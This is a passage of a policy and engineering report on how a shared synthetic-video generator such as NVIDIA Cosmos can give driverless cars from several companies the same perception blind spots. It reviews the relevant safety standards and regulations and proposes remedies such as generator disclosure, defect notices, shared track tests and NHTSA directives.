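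Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a shared generator has left cars from five companies unable to cope with a rare combination of ice and low sun. Nobody records when this combination occurs. There is a 40% chance that it didn't occur anywhere in the region last winter, and if it did, cars with this weakness would have crashed. After a winter with no such crashes, the probability that the cars have the weakness falls to about 4%. The result is the same whether the regulator looks at one company or all five, because they all went through the same winter. A regulator who treated the five records as independent would put the probability at about 0.1%, almost forty times too low.

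The five records would be much stronger evidence if the companies had driven in different regions with separate weather. The shared generator would then even be a reason to pool the records, because all five companies would have been testing for the same gap.

Even then, A's clean record might not apply to B, because A may have closed the gap with its own recordings of overturned lorries, which B doesn't have. Evidence of a failure at A is more useful to B. If investigators trace one of A's crashes to the generator, B has a strong reason to check its own cars, however good B's record is.

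### What standards and rules require

Current standards cover most parts of this problem separately. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, requires engineers to analyse dependent failures when a design relies on redundancy. But as Werling and colleagues explain, it assumes that the car's specified behaviour is safe and deals with departures from it. It also calls for engineers to fix every error they find. This approach suits a broken sensor better than a perception model that will always make some mistakes.

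ISO 21448 covers weaknesses in perception and decision-making that occur without any fault. It puts more emphasis on the situations a car may meet and on monitoring after release. For driverless systems, it recommends turning an acceptable level of risk for the whole car into a target for each component, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI and shifts the focus to data and tools, but it takes the component targets as given.

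When two channels learn from the same generator, one team could analyse dependent failures in the electronics and another could check each channel's training data without either asking whether the two datasets had the same origin. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, suits that question better because it is built around a safety case for the complete product and covers both common causes of failure and the data used in machine learning. Like the ISO standards, though, it applies to one product at a time.

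The newest rules also focus on the individual manufacturer. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In session reports collected by the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

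There are two versions, one of which is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States would have to turn into domestic law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) summarises the draft of that version under six headings: driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, the test environment, the safety case, and monitoring after deployment. Each heading concerns one manufacturer and its own system. An authority that received monitoring reports from several manufacturers could search them for common failures, but such a search isn't one of the six headings.

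Some related work could address training data. A UN working group on AI in vehicles is drafting a reference document that treats data as an engineering product relevant to safety, with provisions for documentation and traceability, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027 on topics for new guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs says include safety cases and data reporting. None of these standards, rules or plans appears to require anyone to compare training sources or failures across companies.

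### The case for sharing a generator

A shared generator also has safety advantages, because many users can look for its gaps and one repair can help them all. This depends on companies reporting the gaps they find, and some may prefer to fix their own cars without telling competitors.

Sharing a world foundation model probably helps the weakest developers most. In Ren and colleagues' fog tests, Cosmos clips improved lane detection far more when the developer had few real clips. A company with little footage may have no better way to prepare its cars for rare events, so safety arguments should compare Cosmos with what that company would otherwise do.

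An improvement of this kind can outweigh a large increase in overlap. Suppose A's system fails in 0.1% of situations, B's fails in 0.3%, and both fail in 0.05%. B then adopts A's generator, which reduces B's failure rate to 0.1%. Even if the two systems now fail in exactly the same situations, which doubles joint failures, total failures fall by half. That is clearly better for passengers in separate cars. But if A and B were two channels in the same car, which fails only when both channels fail, the car would now fail twice as often.

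### Whether a correction reaches the cars

Repairing a generator doesn't change the models already trained with it. If NVIDIA released a version of Cosmos that could draw overturned lorries, Company A would have to repeat its own post-training, generate new clips, retrain its perception model, test it and install it in its cars. A company that had downloaded a ready-made set of clips would still have the old ones. Each company would have to retrain, test and install its own model separately.

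Companies may also have a reason to delay fixing a shared blind spot. Koopman and colleagues argue that a company generally shouldn't count miles driven before its latest safety-relevant change, because a repair can introduce new faults. Retraining a perception model is such a change, so a company with millions of good miles would weaken its evidence by fixing a blind spot that hadn't yet caused a crash. The new generator could also have new defects. Predict2.5, for example, made objects appear from nowhere more often than its predecessor did.

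In the meantime, a company could protect its cars by adding its own recordings of overturned lorries, keeping the cars off certain roads in bad weather, or making them brake for any large object that the lidar detects in their path. It can do these things only if it knows that the gap exists.

### Remedies for the whole industry

The easiest step would be for companies to tell regulators and insurers which generators they have used. A useful record would include each generator's name and version, the share of training data it supplied, the filter that checked the clips, and whether the generator invented the scenes or only re-rendered recorded ones. It should also list major components, because different generators can share them, as Cosmos 3 and Wan 2.2 do with their video encoder. Companies could provide all this in confidence. Disclosure alone wouldn't prevent a crash, but without it an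 insurer can't spread its risks and an investigator can't check whether two crashes have a common source.

Generator makers could also issue defect notices that describe the affected scenes and versions and any repair. Because anyone can download Cosmos, NVIDIA can't contact every user, so the notices would have to be public. They would work better for visible errors than for omissions, which somebody has to discover first. Makers also have little commercial reason to disclose gaps in their models, so regulators or large customers would probably have to require the notices. US recall law is a poor fit because, as Bauranov explains in *Issues in Science and Technology*, NHTSA can compel recalls for defects in vehicles of the same design and manufacture, whereas a generator's defect could affect very different vehicles.

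A common set of real-world tests would directly measure how much developers' blind spots overlap, but it is hard to organise. One company's recordings are of limited use to another whose cameras and lidars differ or sit in different places on the car. Using a generator to convert the recordings could introduce the errors that the test is meant to find.

Physical tests would avoid this. Werling and colleagues describe how engineers can drive past dummy targets on a test track, record everything the sensors detect, and run the recordings through each new version of the software. Several companies could do this with the same overturned dummy lorry, in the same light and weather. The organiser would then publish how many systems failed in each scene, without naming them, because each company's total score would not show whether the systems failed in the same scenes.

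The organiser would also have to keep adding new scenes. Koopman and colleagues warn that once developers have fixed everything a set of tests reveals, the software is free only of the faults those tests can find. A few dozen staged scenes could show whether every company's cars miss the same hazard, but not how often cars fail on real roads.

Aviation offers a model for acting on such a discovery. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators found that ice had disabled its speed sensors and that the pilots had then held the plane in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, and other manufacturers tested their own in icy conditions. Aviation authorities also required airline pilots worldwide to train for high-altitude stalls.

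Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue similar directives for driverless vehicles. If A's car failed dangerously, NHTSA would describe the unsafe behaviour and set a deadline for every operator to test for it and correct it. Each company would choose its own repair. He also proposes that companies report near misses, and that the industry set up a confidential reporting system like the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976.

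This is the most useful of the four proposals for shared blind spots because it doesn't depend on finding the cause. B and C would have to test their cars with an overturned lorry even if nobody knew why A's car had missed one, or that all three companies had used the same generator. Some companies would test for hazards that their cars already handle, but with so few robotaxi operators the extra work should be manageable. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle, since NHTSA lost a quarter of its employees in 2025.

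NHTSA could not issue such directives to the makers of warehouse or household robots, so another organisation would have to do it.
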